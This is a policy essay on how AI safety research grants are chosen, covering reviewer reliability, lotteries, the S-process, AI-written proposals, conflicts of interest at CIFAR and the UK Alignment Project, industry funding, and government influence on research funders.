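Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so a funder also needs to know whether high scores predict good results. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined more than 130,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse (the typical distance from the average) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The association remained after they accounted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so reviewers seemed to learn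 something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the NIH data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, concentrating on applications in the top 20%, where funding decisions are now made. Within that group, scores were poor predictors of which projects would be productive. This is compatible with the earlier, more favourable result, because scores may separate good applications from mediocre ones without separating good from very good.

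Overviews of the research are similarly cautious. The Norwegian protocol quotes a review that called peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". In all such studies, researchers can count what funded projects produced, but not what the rejected ones would have produced with the same money.

Testing whether reviewers' scores predict results is even harder in AI safety, because citations are a poor measure of a project meant to help a regulator or to control systems that don't yet exist. CIFAR could ask independent experts to rate its projects' results a few years later and compare those ratings with the original scores. But with only eight projects, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. For the Alignment Project's 60 grants, a correlation of about 0.25 would be enough. The Alignment Project could therefore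 test much more reliably whether its reviewers can recognise good alignment research, provided that it kept their scores.

### The penalty for novelty

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested how reviewers respond to unusual ideas. At a leading American medical school, 142 researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without knowing who had written them. The team measured novelty by how often a proposal combined medical subject terms that had not appeared together in earlier publications.

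Highly novel proposals got lower scores. These proposals may have been weaker, since many new combinations are new because they don't work. Reviewers may also find it easier to spot problems in an unfamiliar plan than to imagine its benefits. The experiment could not fully distinguish between these explanations because most of the proposed research never took place.

Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own field, which suggests that they noticed flaws outsiders missed. A council that assigns each proposal to the closest specialist may therefore put well-studied subjects at a disadvantage.

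CIFAR and the UK institute both reward originality in their criteria, but this may only partly offset the penalty. A reviewer who doubts a strange idea can give it 9 for originality but 4 for feasibility and 5 for impact. Under CIFAR's weights, feasibility and impact together count twice as much as originality. A funder that wants bold projects could judge feasibility by whether the team can carry out the next step rather than whether the whole idea will work.

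### Drawing lots

If reviewers cannot decide which of two good proposals is better, a funder can choose between them at random. This is called a partial lottery because reviewers still remove the weak proposals first.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional medical research. Assessors decide only whether a proposal is workable and could transform its field, and the council then draws the winners at random from those that qualify. Since 2021, the Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots only when proposals near the funding line are too close to separate.

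The New Zealand method saves reviewers more time and gives novel ideas a better chance, since they only need to pass review. The Swiss method keeps more of the information in the scores. With eight grants to award, CIFAR could fund the five clear favourites and draw the other three by lot from, say, the next eight. Judging by the invented example, little would be lost, since picking B over A by score finds the better proposal about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

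A draw would also prevent favouritism at the cut-off, which matters in a field where reviewers and applicants know each other. Unsuccessful applicants would get an honest explanation too. A researcher who learns that she qualified but lost the draw knows the project is worth submitting elsewhere, whereas an ordinary rejection may persuade her to abandon it.

The main objection to choosing among mid-ranked proposals by lottery is that reviewers may know more than their scores show. If a council member can explain why one of these proposals is better, ignoring the explanation is wasteful. Politicians may also find it hard to defend awarding public money by lot. Both problems are smaller if the draw covers only a few near-ties. Applicants can also improve their odds by submitting more proposals, so a lottery needs a limit on applications per person.

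### Letting one enthusiast decide

The Survival and Flourishing Fund directs money from private donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, to organisations that work on risks to humanity's survival. It uses a different method, the "S-process" (the S stands for simulation), in which several experts, called recommenders, influence how much each applicant receives without having to agree on a ranking.

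Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant showing how valuable the next dollar would be, given how much the applicant has already received. The curve usually slopes downwards, because the first $50,000 might pay for an essential researcher and the tenth $50,000 for a nicer office. Donors draw similar curves for the recommenders to show how much they want to rely on each one's judgement.

In outline, software then hands out the money in small steps:

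1. It finds the recommender whose judgement the donor values most for the next dollar.
2. It gives a small sum to the applicant for whom that recommender's curve is highest, counting all the money that the applicant has received so far.
3. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out or no recommender sees value in spending more.

The recommenders look at the result, discuss it and redraw their curves. Donors can adjust the final amounts.

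Suppose a donor trusts two recommenders equally and has $100,000 to give. Xenia values the first dollar for project P at 10 and for project Q at 6. Yusuf values P at 0 and Q at 6. Each value falls steadily to zero as the project's funding reaches $100,000. In the simulation, Yusuf's half of the money all goes to Q and Xenia's all goes to P, because even after P has received $50,000, she values its next dollar at 5, compared with 3 for Q after Yusuf's $50,000. Each project gets $50,000, even though Yusuf sees no value in P and an average of the opening values would put Q ahead by 6 to 5.

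The S-process favours projects that at least one recommender loves over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This should help novel ideas, which tend to divide reviewers. But one recommender's mistake, or friendship with an applicant, can also lead to a grant that every colleague would have refused. A private donor may accept that risk more readily than a public funder, which has to explain its choices to people who did not choose the recommenders.

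CIFAR has little use for curves that show how much each project should get, because it awards fixed grants of up to C$140,000. The method would suit the Alignment Project better, since its grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and its funders may already apply different criteria. CIFAR could apply the basic idea more simply by reserving one of its eight awards for a proposal that a single reviewer strongly supports, as long as that reviewer gives reasons in writing and has no connection to the applicant.

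### Proposals and reviews written with AI

All these methods depend on proposals taking effort to write, which discourages people from submitting ideas they don't believe in. AI systems have removed much of that effort. In July 2025 the NIH announced a limit of six applications per researcher per year, after finding that some people were submitting very large numbers, including one who sent more than 40 in a single round. The agency also said in its notice, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, that it will not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas.

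The NIH's cap on applications is easier to enforce than its rule on originality, because the agency can count applications but nobody can reliably tell whether a model drafted a proposal or only polished a researcher's draft. A strict ban on AI would also hurt honest applicants who work in a second language and use AI to overcome a disadvantage unrelated to their research.

Neither CIFAR's October 2025 call nor the UK institute's guidance for applicants has a rule on writing proposals with AI. The Alignment Project was more exposed to AI-written applications because its first stage needed only about 1,200 words, and it accepted several applications from one person and any number from one institution, as long as they were distinct. A model can produce a plausible entry of that length in less than a minute. There is no public evidence that AI use explains the 800 applications, which may reflect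 the shortage of money for alignment research. A limit of two applications per lead researcher would still have been almost no burden to serious applicants.

Funders have been stricter with reviewers. The NIH has barred them from using generative AI to analyse applications since 2023, mainly because pasting an unpublished idea into an outside company's system breaches confidentiality. UKRI adopted a similar rule for its assessors in 2024. The concern is greater in AI safety because the company that runs the model may compete with the applicant or be the subject of the research. A funder could avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

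The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, has tested language models as a first filter for health research proposals. The models picked out proposals that seemed unlikely to win, and people checked these before the foundation rejected any. This uses AI to identify the lowest-ranked proposals, which are the ones human reviewers agree on most. Such a filter could have helped the UK institute to read 800 applications in a week, but one trained on past winners might also learn to reject unfamiliar proposals.

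If a council used a model as a cheap source of extra reviews, the Spearman-Brown formula would overstate the reliability of their average score. Runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, and averaging does not remove them. Suppose that 20% of the variation in the model's scores reflects merit, 40% is error that every run repeats and 40% is random. Two runs would correlate at 0.6, and the formula would give a reliability of 0.94 for the average of ten, but only about 31% of the variation in that average would reflect merit (0.20 / 0.64). Human reviewers who trained in the same few laboratories can have the same problem to a lesser degree.

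A model is probably more useful for narrower tasks, such as checking whether a budget adds up or finding earlier work missing from a proposal. Reviewers can verify these findings quickly, and the council still decides which research to fund. If funders also let models score proposals, they should first test them on past applications by comparing the scores with what the projects achieved, though few human panels have had to pass such a test.

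## Conflicts of interest: members who apply and companies that pay

One of CIFAR's first ten AI safety grants went to a member of the council that advises on them. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, received C$100,000 for a year's research on AI agents, as Brooks (2025) reported in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. She wants to turn documents such as training manuals into formal, human-readable rules for an agent. She was already on the council when the call for proposals closed. CIFAR had announced the members on 3 February 2025, and Research Money gave the deadline as 27 February.

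A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to judge fairly also stands to gain from the result. It can exist without any misconduct, and no public evidence suggests that McIlraith judged her own proposal or that it was weak. She benefited professionally, since the grant pays for research and for up to two postdoctoral researchers. Her work on AI safety made her an obvious choice for the council as well as an obvious applicant.

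CIFAR's announcement listed McIlraith's research chair, institute and university but not her council seat. If she had withdrawn from the decision, CIFAR could have said so in one more sentence.

### Bengio's several roles

Yoshua Bengio, who is not on the CIFAR council, also won one of the ten grants. His project trains AI to look for the hidden reasons behind what people say, and he hopes to build a monitor that makes AI agents safer to use. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, CIFAR's first guide to priorities. On the day the report came out, Nicolas Papernot, one of the programme's two directors, said the programme would try to answer some of the report's questions, according to Hemmadi.

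Bengio has two roles in the Alignment Project as well. He is one of its expert advisers, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, holds one of its first 60 grants. The grant supports Scientist AI, which the UK AI Security Institute chose as the first of three examples when it announced the awards. (Canada's C$150 million for LawZero came later and by a separate route.)

The report was probably too broad to give Bengio much of an advantage as an applicant to CIFAR, and other applicants had been able to read the interim version since May 2024. A short list of favoured questions would have been a bigger problem, because its author could have chosen questions to match work already under way.

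Bengio's position at the Alignment Project is harder to assess. Officially, advisers guide the fund's direction and others choose the projects, so he would have had no part in choosing LawZero. But the institute has not published the reviewers' names or any recusals, and its list of advisers includes his posts at the Université de Montréal and Mila but not LawZero.

Even with a complete recusal, the reviewers would have known whose organisation LawZero was, so it could not have been an ordinary applicant. Hiding the name would not have helped, because anyone qualified to judge a proposal for Scientist AI would recognise the project. The alternative, barring every organisation linked to an adviser, would also exclude Redwood Research, whose chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, is an adviser. It would probably also deter some good people from advising.

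Each funder can check for conflicts within its own scheme, but no one is responsible for checking across schemes. A Canadian official who wanted to know how often one researcher's views, projects and organisations appear in publicly funded AI safety would have to compile the answer from press releases in two countries.

### Who would have to leave the room

CIFAR has a code of conduct that binds its reviewers. CIFAR's policy *Use of Generative AI in the Review of Applications* forbids reviewers to paste applications into public online tools, partly because that would breach the code. It is unclear what the code requires when a council member applies for a grant. Neither CIFAR's notice recruiting council members nor its October 2025 call contained a rule on the subject.

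The main federal research funders share a public rulebook, the Government of Canada's *Conflict of Interest and Confidentiality* (2013). It covers the Canada Foundation for Innovation and the three agencies for health, for natural sciences and engineering, and for social sciences and humanities, but not CIFAR. Designated staff, not the reviewer, decide whether a conflict exists. Canada Research Chairs' *Conflict of Interest* applies the same policy to a federal programme that funds professorships. Its definition includes "perceived" and "potential" conflicts and counts professional benefits as well as personal ones, so McIlraith's grant would clearly qualify as a conflict.

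The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the federal health agency, says it has separate conflict policies for its advisory bodies and its peer reviewers. Members of its governing council must also obey the federal Conflict of Interest Act. Separate policies make sense because an adviser can steer a whole programme towards a subject, whereas a reviewer can favour a particular applicant. CIFAR's council members both advise and review, so they need rules for each role.

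A recusal rule has to define which members are too close to an applicant to judge the proposal. Wellcome excludes anyone in the lead applicant's department. At the Foundation for Food & Agriculture Research (FFAR), an American non-profit, *Reviewer Conflict of Interest Policies* bars advisory council members from judging proposals from their own employer. CIFAR could also exclude everyone at the same national AI institute as the applicant. The table applies these three tests to three of the first ten projects, using the affiliations that Brooks gave for the council. It leaves out McIlraith, who would withdraw from her own case under any of them.

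| Project | Same department | Same university | Same institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIlraith (Vector; Toronto) | Papernot | Papernot | Papernot, Pandya |
| Bengio (Mila; Montréal) | Nobody | Régis | Régis, Rabbany, Prud'homme |
| Khomh, Ma and Goebel (Mila and Amii; Polytechnique Montréal and Alberta) | Nobody | Rockwell | Régis, Rabbany, Prud'homme, Rockwell, Lefaivre Škopac |

A rule excluding council members from cases involving colleagues in their own department would have removed Papernot, who co-chairs the council, from McIlraith's case. It would not have removed anyone from Bengio's, although three council members belonged to the institute where he was scientific director. Sharing a department is a poor measure of how close Canadian AI researchers are, because so many of them work together through the institutes.

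The institute rule is strict but workable. If McIlraith had taken no part in judging and every other member had sat out decisions on projects from their own institute, five to eight members could still have judged each of the ten winning projects.

A member who withdraws from reviewing a colleague's proposal can still mark down its rivals. The number of awards is limited, so taking half a point off a competing proposal can help a colleague as much as adding half a point to theirs. To deal with this, Wellcome doesn't let members attend the meeting if they have applied. CIFAR could do the same, but it could not also exclude applicants' colleagues, because all three institutes had projects among the winners and eight of the eleven members would have had to miss the meeting.

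Some funders forbid insiders to apply. The *Conflict of Interest Policy* of the Pacific Institute for the Mathematical Sciences, a Canadian research network, bars members of the institute's directorate from awards that its review panel judges. A ban is easy to understand and check, but at CIFAR it would make council seats unattractive to active researchers. If a professor has a one-in-five chance of winning C$100,000, a ban costs her research group an average of C$20,000 each time she would have applied, and she receives only a small honorarium in return. The council might end up with members who no longer do research or who have enough money from elsewhere.

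### Ten winners and three institutes

All ten of the first projects included a researcher from Mila, Vector or Amii, and eight of the council's eleven members come from the same institutes. Judging whether this reflects favouritism requires knowing who was allowed to apply.

It is unclear whether the first safety call required a tie to an institute, but CIFAR has set such requirements in other schemes. Its 2026 call for Solution Networks had one, as Memorial University's notice shows. An older scheme for machine learning research, described in the University of Guelph's *CIFAR AI Catalyst Grants*, required a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. All ten safety projects included such a chair, which is consistent with the first safety call having the same rule but could also have happened without it.

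The October 2025 call had no such requirement, and only three of the eight winning teams that Davidson listed included someone from an institute. None of the eleven council members named in February 2025 was among the winners. The call was for projects led by social scientists or humanities scholars. Few people at the institutes fit that description, and on the council only Catherine Régis and Geoffrey Rockwell clearly did, so these results do not show that conflicts were handled better.

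Even an open technical call would probably have produced many winners from the institutes, since they were set up to bring Canada's leading AI researchers together. To detect favouritism, CIFAR would have to use the applications and scores it holds to compare success rates for applicants with similar records inside and outside the institutes. Suppose ten of 40 teams with an institute member won, and none of 20 teams without one did. That difference would deserve a closer look, but if only two teams without a member had applied, the result would be almost no evidence of favouritism.

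### Why close reviewers are useful

Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) measured both the harm and the benefit of using reviewers who are close to an applicant. Li studied nearly 100,000 NIH applications and counted a reviewer as close if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work.

Good applicants get cited more, so a simple comparison would not separate favouritism from merit. Li avoided this problem by comparing applicants who had the same number of close reviewers on the panel but a different mix of permanent and temporary members among them. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones but are about as well qualified. If applications of equal quality do better when more of the close reviewers are permanent, that is a sign of bias.

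She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were, so she counted publications that closely matched a proposal but appeared too early for the grant to have paid for them. Applicants often propose work they have already begun, so these early publications exist for rejected applications as well as funded ones.

Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 2.2%, roughly the effect of improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. But panels with members close to the applicant were also better at telling good work from bad, and this gain in knowledge slightly outweighed the bias. Li estimated that ignoring these ties would have reduced the quality of NIH-funded research by 2% to 3%, measured by publications and citations.

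Suppose proposal C deserves 7 points and proposal D deserves 6. An outsider's scores are typically off by 2 points, while a specialist's are off by 1. The outsider will pick C about 64% of the time, and an impartial specialist will pick it about 76% of the time. Now suppose the specialist adds half a point to a colleague's proposal. If the colleague wrote C, the specialist picks C about 86% of the time. If the colleague wrote D, the figure falls to about 64%, which is no worse than the outsider's.

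If the specialist adds a full point to a colleague's score, the specialist is right 92% of the time when the colleague wrote C but only half the time when the colleague wrote D. The average, 71%, is still higher than the outsider's, so a funder that cares only about average quality might keep a fairly biased specialist.

That reasoning leaves out fairness. A biased specialist's mistakes repeatedly help the same people, whereas an outsider's fall on everyone. A researcher with no friends on the council could lose several close decisions in a row for that reason, which would be unfair to her even if the programme's average quality had risen.

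Li's result also doesn't justify letting members judge their own colleagues. The NIH already excludes reviewers with obvious conflicts, such as people at the applicant's institution and recent co-authors, so the close reviewers she studied had no such conflicts. She found a drawback to excluding people who merely know and use an applicant's work, a group that could include almost every qualified reviewer in a field as small as AI safety.

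Her finding seems to conflict with the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own field. But those reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals. Specialists may favor people they know even though they are strict about ideas in their field. If so, a funder could keep some of the benefit of expertise and reduce the bias by hiding applicants' names when specialists first judge the idea. This would work better for the sociologist's study of voice-cloning fraud than for Scientist AI.

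### Financial ties and votes

Financial ties are easier to record than professional closeness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has for years recorded those of its advisory committee members, outside experts who vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe enough to approve. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011.

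Members with a financial interest only in the company that made the drug were more likely to vote for it, with odds 1.49 times those of members with no ties. For members who sat on advisory boards only for that company, the odds were 4.97 times as high. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, the chance would be about 60% for the first group and 83% for the second. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

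The study does not prove that money changed anyone's vote, because companies may recruit advisers who already admire their products. This hardly matters to a funder, since a panel full of one company's advisers will tend to favour that company in either case.

The finding about competitors suggests that the number of companies paying an expert may matter as well as the amount they pay. An AI researcher who consults for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has less reason to favour any one of them than a researcher who works only for OpenAI. But this helps only where the companies' interests differ. All three might dislike a study showing that developers routinely release models before finishing their safety tests, and a researcher who works for all of them would have more reason to avoid it than a researcher who works for one.

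### Company money in the Alignment Project

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million and nearly half of the £12 million in new money that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026. Microsoft joined at the same time, while Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) had backed the fund from the start. AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*).

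Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has advised the fund since its launch in July 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* described him at the time as an OpenAI board member, but the fund's website gives only his university post. He was appointed before OpenAI was announced as a backer. His position is roughly that of Pham-Kanter's members with a tie to a single company, although he advises on the direction of research and does not vote on OpenAI's products. Knowing about the board seat would still help readers interpret his advice on, for example, whether the fund should pay outsiders to look for faults in OpenAI's models.

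Transformer's article also shows that a disclosure can be brief. It compares the new fund with Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of alignment research, and notes in brackets that Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder. The UK institute could add similarly short notes to its list of advisers.

The fund's backers can score applications by their own criteria, and the UK AI Security Institute's guidance also gives them a role in due diligence (background checks on applicants). Applicants must supply the information the backers need for these checks and let them process the data in the form. The institute and its partners may remove an application that fails the checks.

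Background checks are normal and prudent, but sharing proposals with the fund's partners can create conflicts of interest, and the guidance does not explain which partners see which applications. If a researcher proposes to show that a particular developer's safety training is easy to undo, and that developer pays into the fund, it might learn of the weakness and her plan before she has funding. Some partners also offer venture capital to alignment companies, so a start-up could be describing its unpublished idea to a firm that may invest in a competitor. The institute could prevent both problems by keeping proposals away from any partner with a commercial interest in them.

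### Why take the money

Companies have far more money than public funders. In early 2025, Amazon expected capital spending of about US$25 billion a quarter, most of it for AI, according to Research Money. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of CIFAR's C$27 million in less than two hours. Though small for OpenAI, its contribution to the Alignment Project is large for the field. It is worth about US$7.5 million at the exchange rate Transformer used, compared with the roughly US$12 million Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

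Making companies pay can also be defended as fair, because they profit from the systems that create the risk and taxpayers do not owe them free safety research. Papernot suggested another way to make developers pay for testing instead of the regulator or the public: they could use cryptographic methods to demonstrate that their systems have a required property.

Companies can also offer computing power and access to unreleased models. At CIFAR's webinar in February 2025, Papernot said Canada's C$2 billion commitment to computing was "really just keeping us afloat". A company that provides both computing power and model access can enable projects that no CIFAR grant could.

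The main danger is that company money changes which questions researchers ask. This is harder to detect than an altered result, which someone may expose by repeating the experiment. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues reviewed 36 studies from fields such as medicine and nutrition in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018). They found that companies tended to favour research on products and activities they could sell, sometimes at the expense of questions that mattered more for public health.

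The public and the companies want much the same thing from alignment research. The UK government argued at the launch that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", which gives OpenAI a good reason to fund the research. Their interests diverge over research on whether a company tests its models properly, what it should be liable for, or whether it has too much power. It is therefore reasonable to use company money to develop better methods of supervising AI systems, but an audit of a company is poorly served by funding from that company.

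A fund can also gradually come to depend on a company's money. If OpenAI left the Alignment Project, the fund would lose more than a fifth of its money, and staff who knew this might avoid upsetting the company without being asked to. The fund would need to total £56 million for OpenAI's £5.6 million to make up only a tenth of it. Individual researchers depend similarly on companies that provide computing and model access, because a company can withdraw either in the middle of a project.

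### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund gets a larger share of its money from industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an association called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. That October, the Forum set up the fund with more than US$10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn.

At first, the companies gave the job of running the fund to the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit that helped opposing groups work together on policy problems. An advisory committee included independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience in making grants. An outside administrator could at least keep a company from quietly blocking an application, although company experts still had a say through the committee.

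In December 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz forwarded a call from the fund to its researchers. The call covered biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to UCSC's *AI Safety Fund* (2024). These are sensible choices, since tests for both dangers ranked near the top in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues.

They are also comfortable subjects for the companies, because much of the harm would come from criminals or hostile governments misusing a model. The four companies would be less comfortable with a study comparing their own safety practices. A fully independent fund might have picked the same two subjects, so it is impossible to tell from the choice alone whether the companies' comfort played any part. A better test would be whether the fund has ever paid for research that its founders had reason to dislike.

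The Meridian Institute closed in 2025, and the Forum took over managing the fund. The donor companies' own association now runs the grants programme, so it matters more than before that whoever selects the projects is independent. Having rival donors offers some protection, because Google would have little reason to let OpenAI steer money towards OpenAI's favourite approach. But as with the experts Pham-Kanter studied, rivalry doesn't protect against interests that the companies share.

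### The Health Effects Institute

The motor industry and the US government faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Car makers had the money and technical knowledge to study exhaust fumes, but environmental groups and regulators would not have believed the results. The industry had just as little faith in studies by its regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency. In 1980 the industry and the agency set up the Health Effects Institute in Boston to do research that both could accept. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

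The arrangement works in four steps:

1. The EPA and the motor industry normally each pay half of the institute's core budget. Neither can direct its half to a favoured study.
2. The payers can suggest subjects, but a research committee of independent scientists chooses the studies and oversees them.
3. A separate review committee, which had no part in choosing or overseeing a study, examines the final report.
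4. The institute publishes the results, whichever side they help, together with the review committee's comments. It does not recommend policies.

The separation between the Health Effects Institute's two committees matters as much as their separation from its funders. Scientists who picked a study and supervised it for three years want it to succeed, so a different committee reviews the finished work. The UK institute kept research sponsors off its final panel for a similar reason, but did not extend the separation to reviewing finished work.

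The institute's best-known test concerned fine particles in the air. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted, after allowing for differences such as smoking. The EPA used this research to justify strict new limits. Industry groups attacked the study and demanded the data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential. Both sides accepted the institute as a referee. A team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa got access to the records, checked them and tried other methods of analysis. In 2000 the institute published the team's result, a difference of 28%. This supported the original finding, which was expensive for the companies that provided half of the institute's funding.

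Two years later, researchers at Johns Hopkins University discovered that a setting in their statistical software had exaggerated the effect of particles on daily deaths in a large study for the institute. Correcting the error lowered the estimated rise in deaths for each standard increase in pollution from 0.41% to 0.27%. The institute published the correction and had other affected studies reanalysed, although this weakened evidence that the EPA wanted to use.

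In both episodes, the institute published findings that were awkward for one of its payers. Two episodes don't prove that the design removes all influence, but no AI safety fund can offer as much evidence yet.

The Health Effects Institute would be difficult to copy for AI. American law required car makers to show that their emission controls did not create new health risks, which gave them a reason to pay for credible research. AI developers mostly give voluntarily and can stop. The institute could also study air that anyone can sample, whereas an AI institute would need access to systems that companies keep secret. A government could solve both problems with a law that made large developers pay a levy and give approved researchers access. Without such a law, it could still match company contributions and let a committee with no members from the government or the companies choose the projects.

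### Choosing among the remedies

The remedies deal with different problems, so a funder can't simply pick the strictest one.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Members judging their own or a colleague's proposal | Harsh scores for rival proposals |
| Ban on members applying | Members winning grants from their own council | Favours to colleagues; fewer active researchers on the council |
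| Published interests | Hidden ties | The ties themselves |
| Outside reviewers | Loyalty to a local institute | Friendships and rivalries within a small field |
| Pooled money without earmarks | A payer choosing particular projects | Interests that all payers share; fear of losing a payer |

Publishing interests is the easiest of these measures, but it can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt the guessers had been warned. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not enough. Disclosure therefore works best when someone has the power to act on it, such as a chair who can ask a member to leave.

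Outside reviewers are most useful for the few proposals that involve a council member. CIFAR could send such a proposal to three or four reviewers abroad, together with several ordinary proposals that the council had placed close to the funding line. It would fund the member's proposal only if the reviewers ranked it above proposals that had won funding. The ordinary proposals provide a comparison, since an outside panel might be more generous than the council. At two hours a review, four reviewers reading six proposals would spend 48 hours in total, which is manageable when only one or two members apply.

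CIFAR would do better to apply the institute-wide recusal rule to proposals from members' colleagues. Members who withdraw could still answer factual questions in writing, such as whether a dataset exists, before the others discuss the scores. This would keep some of the knowledge that Li found so valuable while removing the vote. CIFAR should also publish which members withdrew from the decision on each winning project. In June 2025, this would have added ten short lines to a press release.

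Company money needs different treatment because the payer, not a member, has the conflict of interest. An earmark, which restricts a contribution to a particular subject, matters less when the fund would have spent that much on the subject anyway. Suppose OpenAI had reserved its £5.6 million for research on scalable oversight. If the fund had already planned to spend £8 million on that, it could use OpenAI's money there and move its own elsewhere, so the earmark would change nothing. If it had planned to spend only £2 million, the earmark would add at least £3.6 million to spending on OpenAI's preferred subject.

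Pooling the money removes that push only if the payers also give up the right to score applications. If each payer applies its own criteria, the fund is closer to several funds that share an application form. The UK AI Security Institute could keep the companies' computing and expert help, let them comment publicly on the research agenda, and leave the selection to people the companies don't employ or pay. OpenAI has said that its grant would not influence how the fund selects projects, so it should not object to a rule that makes this binding on every company.

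CIFAR allows people from industry to join a Solution Network, but they must join for their expertise and not as representatives of an employer, and CIFAR pays them no stipend. This rule lets a team use a company engineer's knowledge without giving the company a formal say. It would be harder to apply to computing or model access, because the company itself has to agree to provide them. Before a project that relies on either begins, the researcher needs a written promise that the company will not withdraw access because it dislikes the findings, and that she can publish without its permission.

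## Government influence and scientific independence

A government that pays for safety research can put pressure on it just as a company can, and has more ways to do so. Without reading any proposals, a minister can change a funder's budget or mandate (its official statement of purpose), appoint people who share the government's aims, or rename an institute to show which work the government values. The minister can also attach conditions to grants and seat an official among the people who choose projects.

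Each of these powers also has an ordinary use. Someone has to set the budget, and a mandate that nobody could change would soon be out of date in a field like AI. Separating the purposes of research from its methods and findings helps distinguish direction from interference. Elected politicians may decide that public research should reduce fraud or strengthen defence. They interfere when they overrule researchers on whether a method works, which team can carry it out or what the results were, because these are scientific questions. A priority that a ministry publishes before a funding call opens applies to every applicant, but one added afterwards can be aimed at a particular person.

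Suppose the sociologist wins her grant and finds that cloned voices easily fool the telephone identity check at a federal benefits office. If a minister then asked CIFAR to hold back her report until after an election, that would be interference. The minister could also decide that next year's call should be about hospitals, which would be setting a priority unless the aim was to avoid more findings like hers. Outsiders would struggle to tell which it was, because the decision would look the same and governments rarely put such motives on record.

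### What the Haldane principle protects

Britain has written a version of this distinction, the Haldane principle, into law. The principle is named after Richard Haldane, a politician who led a review of the machinery of government in 1918, although the name became common only in the 1960s. Under section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, decisions on research proposals are best made after evaluating their "quality and likely impact", for example by peer review. Ministers "must have regard to" the principle when they give money to UKRI, set conditions on that money or direct how UKRI spends it.

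This wording is weaker than the principle's reputation suggests. A minister who must have regard to a principle has to consider it, but may depart from it for a good reason. The definition also leaves open who decides, so a minister who read the peer reviews and then personally picked the winners could argue that the decision had followed an evaluation. When the government added the principle to the bill in February 2017, the British Academy (2017), the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, said this would ensure that people with the right expertise made the decisions, but the Act does not guarantee that.

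Ministers set UKRI's budget and divide it among the agencies. They can reclaim money if UKRI breaks their conditions, and UKRI must follow their directions on spending. Ministers must publish the size of each grant and any share they reserve for a particular agency.

Parliament wrote a much firmer rule for Research England, the part of UKRI that gives English universities their general research funding. Ministers may not frame conditions or directions around particular programmes of research, and any they impose must apply to every university or every university of a given type. A court could tell fairly easily whether a minister had broken this rule, whereas it is much harder to prove that a minister failed to consider a principle.

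Ministers must consider the Haldane principle in their dealings with UKRI, but this duty does not cover the Alignment Project's grants, because the AI Security Institute, which runs the fund, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. UKRI was one of nine partners when the UK government launched the fund, and the duty does apply when ministers give UKRI the money from which it contributes. General public law would still require ministers to act rationally and fairly when the institute makes an award. There is no public evidence that a minister has intervened in the fund's choices, but the department could change the selection procedure without going to Parliament.

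### New names in London and Washington

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, objected that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the institute's remit.

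Kyle's claim is well supported for alignment, because less than six months later the institute launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million, which gave researchers working on loss of human control more money to apply for than before. But the objection is valid for research on bias. Researchers who wanted to test whether a welfare algorithm treats ethnic groups differently could still apply to UKRI, but the government had said that its main AI research body would not focus on bias.

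In March 2025, before the US AI Safety Institute was renamed, Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that housed it, had sent the institute's research partners a new cooperation agreement. The agency had removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it wanted partners to contribute, dropped work on labelling synthetic content, and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". One researcher who worked with the institute told Wired that ordinary users would end up with AI that was discriminatory and unsafe.

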